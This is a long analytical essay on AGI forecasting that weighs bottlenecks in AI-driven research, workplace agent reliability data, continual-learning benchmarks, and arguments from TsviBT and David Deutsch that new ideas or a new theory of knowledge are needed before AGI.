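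Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck in the loop. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to writing code and the other half to deciding what to test and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10)). Even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since the amount of code increased 45-fold while progress became about twice as fast.

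The usual reply is that AI will take over the other half as well, by choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public report. The evidence on research taste is mixed. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. But they rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". This looks like real improvement, though people are still much better at designing such tests.

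### Compute, data and money

Even without a bottleneck in research, the spending behind the four drivers can't grow at the present rate for long. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and that figure tripled every year, it would reach $81 billion in 2030 and $729 billion in 2032. Chip production and electricity supply would probably limit growth before then. Many people who hold this view therefore concentrate on the next few years, and they expect progress from larger budgets to slow if AGI does not arrive by the early 2030s.

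Todd answers doubts about whether the money will last by pointing to sales, which help to pay for the next round of computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to about 47% for the quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That rate would still multiply its revenue by 4.7 in a year, so it does not yet suggest that the money is about to run out.

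The supply of good text is also limited, and the largest models have already trained on much of what is on the internet. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for this, because developers can keep creating new programming and mathematics problems with checkable answers. They have far fewer such problems for tasks like negotiating a contract or choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

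### Results from real workplaces

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the extrapolations already fail inside the companies that build AI. He compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do the work employees give them. His ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. For the same models, estimates based on benchmark scores and METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

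If the calculation above starts from 12 minutes, a month of work is 9.7 doublings away instead of 5.75. Counting from October 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2030 at the four-month rate and in mid-2032 at the seven-month rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which would make both dates too early.

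One reply he discusses is that some of the tasks employees give agents may be impossible, which would badly distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents look much better when the required success rate is lower. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours on real work. A one-month horizon is 6.4 doublings beyond that, or about 26 months away at one doubling every four months.

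In the same data, the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did. An agent that succeeds half the time and sometimes needs human help can already save an employer a lot of time, but a research loop that runs without people needs much higher reliability. On that measure, the workplace data favour the later dates.

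## The view that important research ideas are still missing

Many AI researchers think AGI is possible but that current methods lack something that more computing power will not supply. For example, a language model's weights stop changing when its developers finish training it, and this would still be true of a model ten times as large. If general intelligence includes learning on the job, researchers have to find a way to add it. Trends like METR's are a poor guide to such gaps because they track tasks that existing methods handle well enough to measure.

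### The AAAI survey

The figure people quote most often for this view comes from a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey was part of AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed the wider community.

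The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* presents the 76% as a share of all 475, but respondents could skip topics. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on AGI drew a similar response, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

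The wording includes no date, so someone who expects the missing idea in 2028 would give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2128. It also doesn't define a current approach, so respondents could have counted the first reasoning systems, then only months old, as either more scaling or something new. Many respondents did have a particular ingredient in mind, namely symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought these methods would have to supply at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. That guess now looks doubtful for mathematics, because four months after the report came out, language models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

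According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel saw shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Other critics also see shortcomings in learning from few examples, generalising beyond the training data and reliability.

### Learning that lasts

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the memory problem to 1989, when researchers trained neural networks on one task after another and found that later training could overwrite what a network had learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so changing them for a new task disturbs what it learned for earlier tasks. Developers of language models mostly avoid the problem by freezing the weights after training.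 An agent can still keep notes, files and past conversations, and several tests from 2026 measure how much these records help.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five leading agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one run an agent kept its files and history from earlier problems, and in another it started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience helped them reach a good solution sooner but did not reliably help them reach a better one. (Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.)

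*Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 series of five professional assignments. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. These scores understate how often the system passes the assignments it attempts, because an agent that fails the second assignment in a series automatically loses the last three as well. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would pass about 46% of the assignments and finish 24% of the series. The result fits an agent that is fairly good at each assignment and doesn't improve much during a series, although the later assignments may also be harder.

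*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests systems on problems with hidden regularities, such as an opponent's strategy, that they can discover only through experience. Keeping the record of past tasks in the model's context worked better than using software designed to manage memory. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks slightly above the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily learn better from experience.

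Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He bases this on an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units so they can learn something new. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. The two may be right, but the leading systems in the 2026 tests still depend on notes and saved history, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage fairly describes what happens without those aids.

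### Learning from few examples and generalising

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated recordings of human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, compares this with a deliberately generous estimate of 23 years of practice for a human professional, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The post argues that developers can't make up the difference with more data, because for most skills the data do not exist. For instance, psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, and few business deals made in private leave a transcript. François Chollet had already made learning efficiency central to his definition of intelligence.

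Language models complicate the comparison because they learn in two ways. Training, which changes their weights, takes enormous amounts of text and practice. But they can also pick up a rule from a few examples in their context, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that in a new game they can do this with fewer moves than most people need. The gap between models and people has narrowed a lot for anything that fits into the context. However, models lose what they learned this way when the context ends, and lasting learning through changes to the weights is still slow.

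Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training data and badly on inputs that differ from it. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even. When given an odd number, it still wrote 0 as the last digit, because every number in its training had ended in 0. A person would have understood that the task was to copy the number.

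*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* made the boldest version of this criticism, claiming that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The post had given AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032, partly because of this supposed inability. Such confidence is now hard to defend. But the proof is much weaker evidence about how AI handles unfamiliar problems whose answers a computer can't check, and Marcus still considers robustness outside such tests the main unknown.

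### Planning and reliability

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, emphasises planning at several levels of detail. For example, someone in a New York office who wants to go to Paris has to get to the airport. That requires taking a taxi, which requires leaving the building, which requires standing up. LeCun thinks that predicting the next word is the wrong foundation for this kind of planning. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that AI should learn a model of the world, largely by watching it, and use the model to plan at each level.

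Language models plan computer work better than this criticism suggests. In May an agent could already complete most software tasks that take an expert three hours, which requires dividing them into parts. However, people at OpenAI still do most of the high-level planning, and robots are much further behind. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI says nobody can yet build a robot that performs at human level across a broad range of tasks. It also suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks, which is more hopeful than the survey's 76% might suggest.

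It is less clear that unreliability comes from missing ideas. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that if language models disappointed economically, it would be because people still had to check everything they produced. AAAI reported in 2025 that most scientists doubted that the problem of false statements would be solved soon. According to Brookings, one OpenAI model made up answers about 37% of the time that year, compared with nearly 60% for the older GPT-4o. However, the company's latest reasoning systems did worse than their predecessors.

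METR's curve gives a rough idea of how far agents are from being highly reliable. The agent in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about 17 seconds. Nobody has properly measured agents at such high success rates, and faulty tasks may cause some of the failures, so the true horizons could be much longer. If the curve kept its shape and the horizon kept doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach a full working day in a little over two years. Of all these gaps, reliability seems the most likely to close without a new idea.

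### What people do for the machine

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that AI succeeds because people first turn hard problems into easy ones, and that they overlook how much of the work they do themselves. He borrows Herbert Simon's idea of a *well-structured problem*, which has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves. Chess is an example. Climate change isn't well structured, since people disagree about whether the task is to emit less carbon, take more of it out of the air or build flood barriers.

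Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to language models, including the training data, the arrangement of the network, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists one thing that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its parameters by *gradient descent*, the standard training procedure. As an example, he cites a study in which Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could consult a model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt for the model that worked alone, while the doctors who could consult a model wrote their prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat therefore credits the better results of the model working alone to the people who wrote its prompt.

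Roitblat also argues that some problems need an insight that no step-by-step procedure will provide. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try one arrangement after another. The insight is that opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. He thinks a model can repeat such an insight if someone has published it, but can't find a new one, because it can't switch to an approach that its designers did not build in.

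Much of the list is about how people build the machine, which doesn't seem to count against its generality, since people don't design their own brains either. "Adjusting parameters" describes what a trained model does no better than "strengthening synapses" describes what a student does in an exam, because the adjusted weights can contain methods for breaking problems up. The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't even come with a stated goal. Roitblat's claim about insight also looks much weaker now that agents have solved a problem that had no published solution to repeat.

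His point about choosing and framing problems has held up better. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, and mathematicians had stated exactly what would count as a solution long before any agent started work. When METR gave models the much less structured task of designing useful new tests of AI, its own staff were still clearly better at it.

### Why insights might set the date

If ideas are missing, the date of AGI depends on how people find them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), a LessWrong post, describes the "conceptual AGI" view. On this view, people will build the first AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. Past examples of such ideas are gradient descent, probability distributions and universal computation. Few people are good at finding these ideas, and often people can't find one until they have found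 another that it depends on.

The view could be true even if people already have all the ideas they need and only have to combine them. But TsviBT thinks, without great confidence, that some are still missing.

The order of discovery makes a large difference to the date. Say each missing idea takes ten years to find on average, and is as likely to turn up in one year as in the next. If researchers have to find *n* ideas one after another, the chance that they have them all within *t* years is:

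P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!), where x = t ÷ 10

This is called an Erlang distribution, and TsviBT suggests starting a forecast from a mixture of several. The last column shows what happens if researchers can look for all the ideas at once.

| Ideas missing | One after another, within 10 years | One after another, within 20 years | All at the same time, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
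| 1 | 63% | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 40% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 10% |

Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so a forecaster has to average over the possibilities. In 2023 TsviBT estimated a 3–10% chance that AGI would arrive in the next 10 to 15 years and a median arrival date of around 2075, but described these figures as little better than guesses. *Continual Learning* argues that the lack of progress on lasting memory makes AGI's arrival date impossible to predict.

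On this view, the enormous growth in computing power matters less than it seems, because companies are not multiplying the number of people who have fundamental ideas about intelligence. TsviBT also doubts that AGI needs just one more thing, such as continual learning, because a method can have the right name without being as powerful as AGI requires. For example, programs have mastered chess and Go through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves, but children's play is far richer.

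### The reply from past progress

Many supposed obstacles to AI have disappeared without any obvious breakthrough, and several readers of TsviBT's post expected this to continue. Max H argued that evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so there can't be very many separate hard problems, and that language models show some of them can be solved quickly. Raemon doubted that new concepts are the obstacle. He argued that invention is mostly combining concepts one already has, and that models instead lack persistence and the habit of noticing when their thinking has gone wrong, both of which more varied training might supply. Vladimir Nesov, who was more cautious, thought a field with many new components to experiment with can advance by tinkering, even if nobody understands much, but that the chance of AGI soon should fall if a year or two passes without significant breakthroughs.

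One gap from that discussion has closed. In 2023 TsviBT wrote that it would be impressive if a language model could tell valid proofs from invalid ones across a reasonable range of mathematics. At the 2025 olympiad, models wrote correct proofs in ordinary language, which they could hardly have done without recognising many of their own mistakes. OpenAI's agents have since written a far longer proof that passes a computer check. Developers achieved these results with longer chains of thought, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a great deal of computation, all of which they knew about before 2023.

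Researchers have made less progress on catastrophic forgetting. Since 1989 they have tried replaying old examples, protecting important weights and adding new units, and networks have become vastly larger, but the leading models still do not update their weights while in use. This may be partly because the feedback needed for such learning is slow. A computer can check a proof at once, but it may take months to find out whether a lesson from work was worth remembering. The problem could become unimportant if an agent with good notes did its job as well as a person who remembers, but the agents that Qin and colleagues tested did not improve much with experience.

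TsviBT has another reason for discounting gaps that close. Developers train models on short, clear tasks that are easy to score, and these are also the tasks on which observers find it easiest to be impressed. Success on them can therefore make a model look more capable than it is at everything else. Asked for better tests, TsviBT named three things that AI would not be able to do soon:

- invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own;
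- do insightful science without help;
- match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data.

The third test is the most exact. The better algorithms that Kaplan credits for recent progress are not enough to pass it, because he measures training in computing operations, and a model can need fewer operations without needing less text.

Whether the proof gap supports the reply also depends on what counts as an idea. If reasoning systems were only an improvement on existing methods, then such improvements were enough to overcome a supposed obstacle. If they were a significant idea, the conceptual view survives, but ideas are arriving faster than TsviBT's dates imply. OpenAI released its first reasoning system less than two years after ChatGPT. If AGI needs three more ideas, the chance of finding all three within a decade is about 8% if each takes ten years on average, and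 about 88% if each takes two.

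## The view that the theory of knowledge must advance first

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks AGI requires a new idea from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Most others who think AGI needs new ideas expect AI researchers to find them. Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible, but in 2012 he wrote that sixty years of work had brought it no closer. He argued that researchers were trying to program an ability nobody could describe, and that most of them misunderstood how it works.

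Deutsch made this case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in "Creative Blocks" (2012), an essay for the online magazine Aeon. The Oxford Martin School (2012) carries a shorter version of the essay. He did not number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. A general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process, including everything a brain does, so AGI is possible.
2. What sets general intelligence apart is the ability to create new explanatory knowledge.
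3. Nobody can specify that ability by listing inputs and correct outputs, because nobody knows the outputs in advance.
4. People do not derive explanations from data by induction.
5. A programmer therefore needs a theory of how minds create explanations, and finding one is a problem in epistemology.
6. No existing theory is detailed enough to program.

It follows that nobody can build AGI until epistemology advances.

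### Why a computer can do whatever a brain does

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. With the right program, it can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Turing's claim left open whether a computer could also reproduce what physical objects do. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls this the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, after the logician Alonzo Church, Turing and Deutsch.

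The argument for it comes from quantum theory, which describes a physical system by a set of numbers and gives an exact rule for how they change. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that can reproduce any such change by combining a few kinds of elementary operation. An ordinary computer can do the same by calculating the numbers, but it may need far more time and memory. Describing 300 two-state quantum particles can take 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

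A brain is a finite physical object. If it obeys the laws of physics, some program on a large enough computer would do everything it does. Deutsch gave a more concrete version of this argument in a podcast interview (Patel, in *David Deutsch*). In his example, mathematical insight depends on a particular part of the brain, and someone is born without that part. The part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and released the same chemicals would do the same job, so the person would gain the missing ability.

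In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), one of several interviews with the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, Deutsch claims only to have proved that the principle holds if quantum theory is true. Physicists still have no complete quantum theory of gravity, so the proof could fail for some extreme processes. It could fail for brains only if they depended on physics that no established theory describes. Brains might also use quantum effects that an ordinary computer could simulate only very slowly, but Deutsch and most of his colleagues find this implausible, and even then a quantum computer could run the program.

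The principle shows that the program exists, but not how to find it. A program that plays perfect chess exists in the same sense, but nobody has found one.

Deutsch also uses universality to reject the idea of a superintelligence whose thoughts people could never understand. He argues that any computer can run any other computer's programs, given enough time and memory, and that people could use the same technology to add to their own speed and memory. He may be right that people could eventually understand the same ideas, but there could still be a large difference in power in the meantime, since a mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds.

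### What counts as creating an explanation

For Deutsch, an explanation is an account of what is there, how it behaves and why. Popper wrote mainly about how scientists test theories. In *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), Deutsch adds that the purpose of science is explanation, and that testing matters because physicists use it to choose between explanations.

A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. *The Beginning of Infinity* contrasts the explanation of winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis with a Greek myth in which the goddess Demeter, in her grief, makes the world cold every year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Replacing Demeter with another god, or her grief with anger, would leave a story that accounts for winter just as well. But changing the angle of the axis would make the tilt explanation predict the wrong length of day almost everywhere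 on Earth.

People other than scientists also create explanations. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes our distant ancestors learning to make fire by watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. Deutsch thinks nobody could copy such a complicated sequence without guessing what each action was for. Children learn language through similar guesses. On this view, the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and people are the only animals that have it.

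Patel objected that a cat may climb onto a worktop and jump at a door handle without ever having seen another cat do so, and that it seems to have formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar places, and that another cat in the same situation would do the same thing. A wolf dodges trees it has never seen in much the same way, but it can't sit by a campfire and tell a story about the hunt. If a program without creativity can produce such flexible behaviour, AGI will be hard to recognise, because behaviour alone will often fail to show whether a machine is creative.

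Explanations can also lead to things that biological evolution can't produce. Evolution works through small changes, each of which has to leave an organism that can live. Deutsch told Naval that evolution could never produce an animal that deflects asteroids, because dangerous impacts are millions of years apart and so exert no evolutionary pressure. An engineer, by contrast, can propose a new aeroplane tail in one sentence, and a colleague can find a fault in it before anyone builds the plane.

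### Why nobody can list the right answers

Programmers can usually say what a program should do before they write it. For one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, they could list every temperature with its correct answer, such as 32 for 0 and 212 for 100. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet* quote a passage from David Deutsch's full essay about a customer who asks for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. If the customer gave the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, the program's answer would not be new, because the customer would already have thought of it. Another LessWrong post, *Creative blocks*, quotes Deutsch's conclusion that general intelligence differs in this respect from everything else a program can do.

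The customer could supply a test for good explanations instead of a list. One commenter suggested that a program could generate hypotheses at random and keep those that fit the data, but there would be too many candidates to check. In *The Deutsch Files I*, a January 2024 interview with Naval, Deutsch points out that *On the Origin of Species* is among all possible hundred-page books, but that nobody could have found it by looking through them. With 2,000 characters per page and 30 possible symbols, there are more than 10^295,000 such books. Deutsch accepts that thinking is a search in a broad sense, but argues that it has no fixed objective because people revise what they are looking for as they go. His critics disagree with him mainly on a few points, including whether a better-guided search could succeed.

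Deutsch also told Naval that nobody can ever define creativity, since a program built to fit the definition could never go beyond it. His example was that a program confined to the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, which shows that some true statements can't be proved from such axioms. The example doesn't work as it stands, because those axioms are strong enough to prove a coded version of Gödel's theorem about themselves. But the premise doesn't depend on the example, since it requires only that nobody can write down good explanations before somebody has thought of them.

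### Popper's case against induction

Popper argued that neither people nor machines can derive explanations from observations alone, however many they have. If he was right, a developer who gives up on specifications and lets a machine learn from data cannot rely on induction to produce the explanation.

Part of his case is logical and goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. However many white swans someone has seen, it doesn't follow that the next one will be white. The past success of generalising from experience doesn't justify it either, because expecting it to keep working is another such generalisation. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of habit, but Popper thought they don't reason this way at all. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, so observations can eliminate a theory even though they can't establish one.

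Popper also denied that observation comes first. He once told a lecture audience to observe, and they wanted to know what to observe. People need a problem or an expectation before they can tell which of the countless things in front of them matter. Even seeing a repetition requires a prior idea, because no two events are exactly alike. Someone who sees two sunrises as a repetition must already think that the differences between them, such as the clouds and the date, are unimportant.

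The same data also fit many generalisations, as the formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 showed. Deutsch gives the example of calendar years. He saw the year begin with 19 on thousands of days in a row, yet he was not surprised when it began with 20. He understood how people number years, so he knew when the pattern would break. Some LessWrong readers replied that a program given a longer series of dates could have learned this too. It probably could, because counting is a regularity in the dates themselves.

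Gravity is a better example, because the explanation appears nowhere in the data. In 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune after Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Mercury's orbit also drifted from what Newton's theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree each century. Because an unseen planet had explained Uranus's orbit, Le Verrier proposed another one near Mercury, but astronomers never found it. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a theory in which gravity is the curving of space and time by mass, not a force. Planets follow the straightest possible paths through this curved space and time.

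Another thousand years of planetary positions would only have shown more of the same drift. Einstein started from a problem in Newton's theory, which Deutsch described to Naval. The theory required gravity to act instantly across any distance, and nobody could say what that meant. Einstein's theory also predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggests. Astronomers first measured this bending during an eclipse in 1919, so Einstein had no measurements of it to extrapolate from.

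A Bayesian can accept that people have to invent theories and still hold that evidence makes some of them more probable. Popper replied that probability is the wrong aim. A theory that covers planets and comets can't be more probable than the part of it that covers planets, since it can be wrong in more ways. But scientists prefer the broader theory because it is more informative.

In 1983 he and the philosopher David Miller went further and published a proof that evidence never gives inductive support. Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation* mentions that Deutsch has recently worked on this theorem. It's easiest to follow with the woman in Norway from the start of this report, whose confidence in a tilted axis rose from 30% to 89% when she learned that Australia has opposite seasons. Popper and Miller would split her hypothesis into two statements that are together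 equivalent to it:

- *Either the axis is tilted or Australia has opposite seasons.* The news alone proves this, so its probability rises from 33.5% to 100%.
- *If Australia has opposite seasons, then the axis is tilted.* The probability of this falls from 96.5% to 89.1%.

The gain of 66.5 points and the loss of 7.4 add up to the 59-point rise in the hypothesis. For any hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*, the change in the "if" statement is

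−(1 − P(*h* | *e*)) × (1 − P(*e*))

which can never be positive. Popper and Miller took the "if" statement to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and concluded that evidence never supports that part.

The arithmetic is right, but many Bayesians reject this way of dividing the hypothesis. A tilted axis also implies weeks of unbroken summer daylight near the poles. Other things being equal, the news from Australia makes that claim more probable too, although the claim is about a different place. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to abandon Bayesian updating. Deutsch's own objection, that updating can choose between existing guesses or adjust them but can't produce a new one, is simpler and stronger.

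The most ambitious form of Bayesianism, called Solomonoff induction, is meant to avoid this problem by starting with every hypothesis that a program can express and favouring the shortest programs. Deutsch told Naval that this is backwards, because what counts as simple depends on what computers can do, which depends on the laws of physics, so nobody can use simplicity to choose those laws. He says quantum computers, for example, changed what counts as simple. But an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one with a program of fixed length, so quantum computing greatly changes how long some calculations take but hardly changes the length of the shortest program. In any case, nobody can carry out Solomonoff's full calculation, so it doesn't give a programmer a way to find an explanation in a reasonable time.

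### The theory a programmer would need

Popper's alternative was conjecture and criticism. Deutsch thinks this is correct but far from detailed enough to program. A program that repeatedly guessed an explanation, looked for faults, and discarded the guess if it found any would need a way to make guesses worth criticising. Naval observes that people seem to rule out almost all possible ideas before considering any, and Deutsch agrees that nobody knows how creativity works. The program would also have to recognise bad arguments on subjects that experiments can't settle, such as justice, and notice when it was working on the wrong problem.

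*The Beginning of Infinity* offers a test for such theories: someone who can't program a thing hasn't understood it. By that standard nobody, including Popper, has understood creativity. Deutsch concludes that building AGI is a problem for philosophy, not computer science or neuroscience. He compares attempts to turn experiences and rewards into ideas with attempts to cure infections by balancing the body's humours. He thinks programmers can't guess what to aim for without Popper's philosophy, though accepting it would not be enough to build AGI.

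### What the conclusion depends on

Deutsch needs the universality of computation to support his confidence that somebody will eventually build AGI, but not his conclusion that nobody can build it yet.

He also gives the rejection of induction more space than its importance warrants. If Popper is right that nothing ever learns by induction, language models must learn some other way. The training procedure adjusts the weights, compares the result with real text and adjusts them again, which sounds rather like trial and the elimination of error. Popper's argument shows that "it generalises from data" is a poor account of how a machine could come to create explanations, but it doesn't rule out a trained machine creating them.

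The argument depends more on the claim that nobody can list an AGI's outputs in advance, because that claim rules out the usual way of specifying software. But it doesn't prove that programmers need a theory of knowledge, since evolution produced people without a specification or a theory.

The argument is that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations, that nobody can build a machine with that ability without a theory of how it works, and that nobody has such a theory. Few people would claim that a detailed theory exists, so the conclusion rests mainly on the claim that people must understand the ability before they can build it. Critics dispute that claim most.

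The definition of AGI matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI by how well a machine does professional work, and Deutsch told Naval that much of what people do needs no creativity. Someone could therefore accept Deutsch's whole argument and still expect a machine that meets the panel's definition, or comes close to it, in the 2030s.

### AI, persons and tests

Deutsch concludes that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", a point from a talk that Siskin records in *Knowledge Creation and AI*. His main example is chess. He argues that since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose an interesting move over a winning one, invent a different game or refuse to play. Better chess programs are therefore moving away from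 general intelligence. The example fits language models less well, because their developers have kept widening the range of what one model can do.

Deutsch also thinks an AGI would be a person. People are the beings that create explanations, and he considers it racist to deny a program that status because it runs on silicon. Permanently switching off its computer could then be murder. If someone copied it, society would have to decide whether the copies shared one vote. Deutsch told Naval that this is manageable, since children and foreign residents already have human rights without a vote. He doesn't expect the number of copies to explode, because each would need hardware that somebody has to pay for. Developers would have to educate an AGI as parents bring up a child, since training it with constant rewards and punishments would damage its creativity. AGIs could be as dangerous as people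 are, and he thinks the best protection is to give them full rights in an open society. Many philosophers would base such rights on the capacity to suffer, but Deutsch says only that the problem of subjective experience is closely connected with the problem of AGI.

Deutsch argues that behavioural tests can't settle whether a program is an AGI, because a test needs a fixed standard of success and creativity has none. The Turing test needs a judge who can already think, so developers can't automate it and train a program to pass. Fooling a judge for longer is also no reason to think a program is closer to being a person. He repeated his case against the Turing test in April 2023 in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*, an interview with Tanett (2023). Testing for disobedience would make even less sense, since refusing to take the test should raise the score. Even so, he shares Turing's expectation that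 people will know an AGI when they see one.

The breakthrough in the theory of knowledge could come soon or late. Deutsch argues that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information that makes the difference must lie in the small part of human DNA that differs from a chimpanzee's. He infers that the answer can't be very complicated and that a single idea may be all that is missing, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". But as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees already have three, the difference in DNA accounts for only the fourth, while a programmer has to supply all four. The argument also doesn't show when the discovery will come, and Deutsch thinks nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge.

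### What Deutsch has said about language models

In January 2024 Deutsch told Naval that he used ChatGPT many times a day and had expected a chatbot that good to take decades. His view of AGI had not changed, because he saw no understanding or creativity in it, only an enormous increase in quality, which he compared to the better acceleration of an electric car. The day before, he had asked for a picture of Socrates with the young Plato, who he said should have a wrestler's build. The program drew Plato muscular and bare-chested, and did not clothe him despite several further requests. Deutsch thought even the worst human artist would have understood. His criticism of the product was fair, but the example is weak evidence about what such systems can ever do.

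He was more specific about mathematics, comparing the models to students who practise for tests without grasping the subject, and added, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He did not expect them to prove it or anything like it. The conjecture, also called the Riemann hypothesis, is an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, and the community that maintains the language certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the day after the proof's release.

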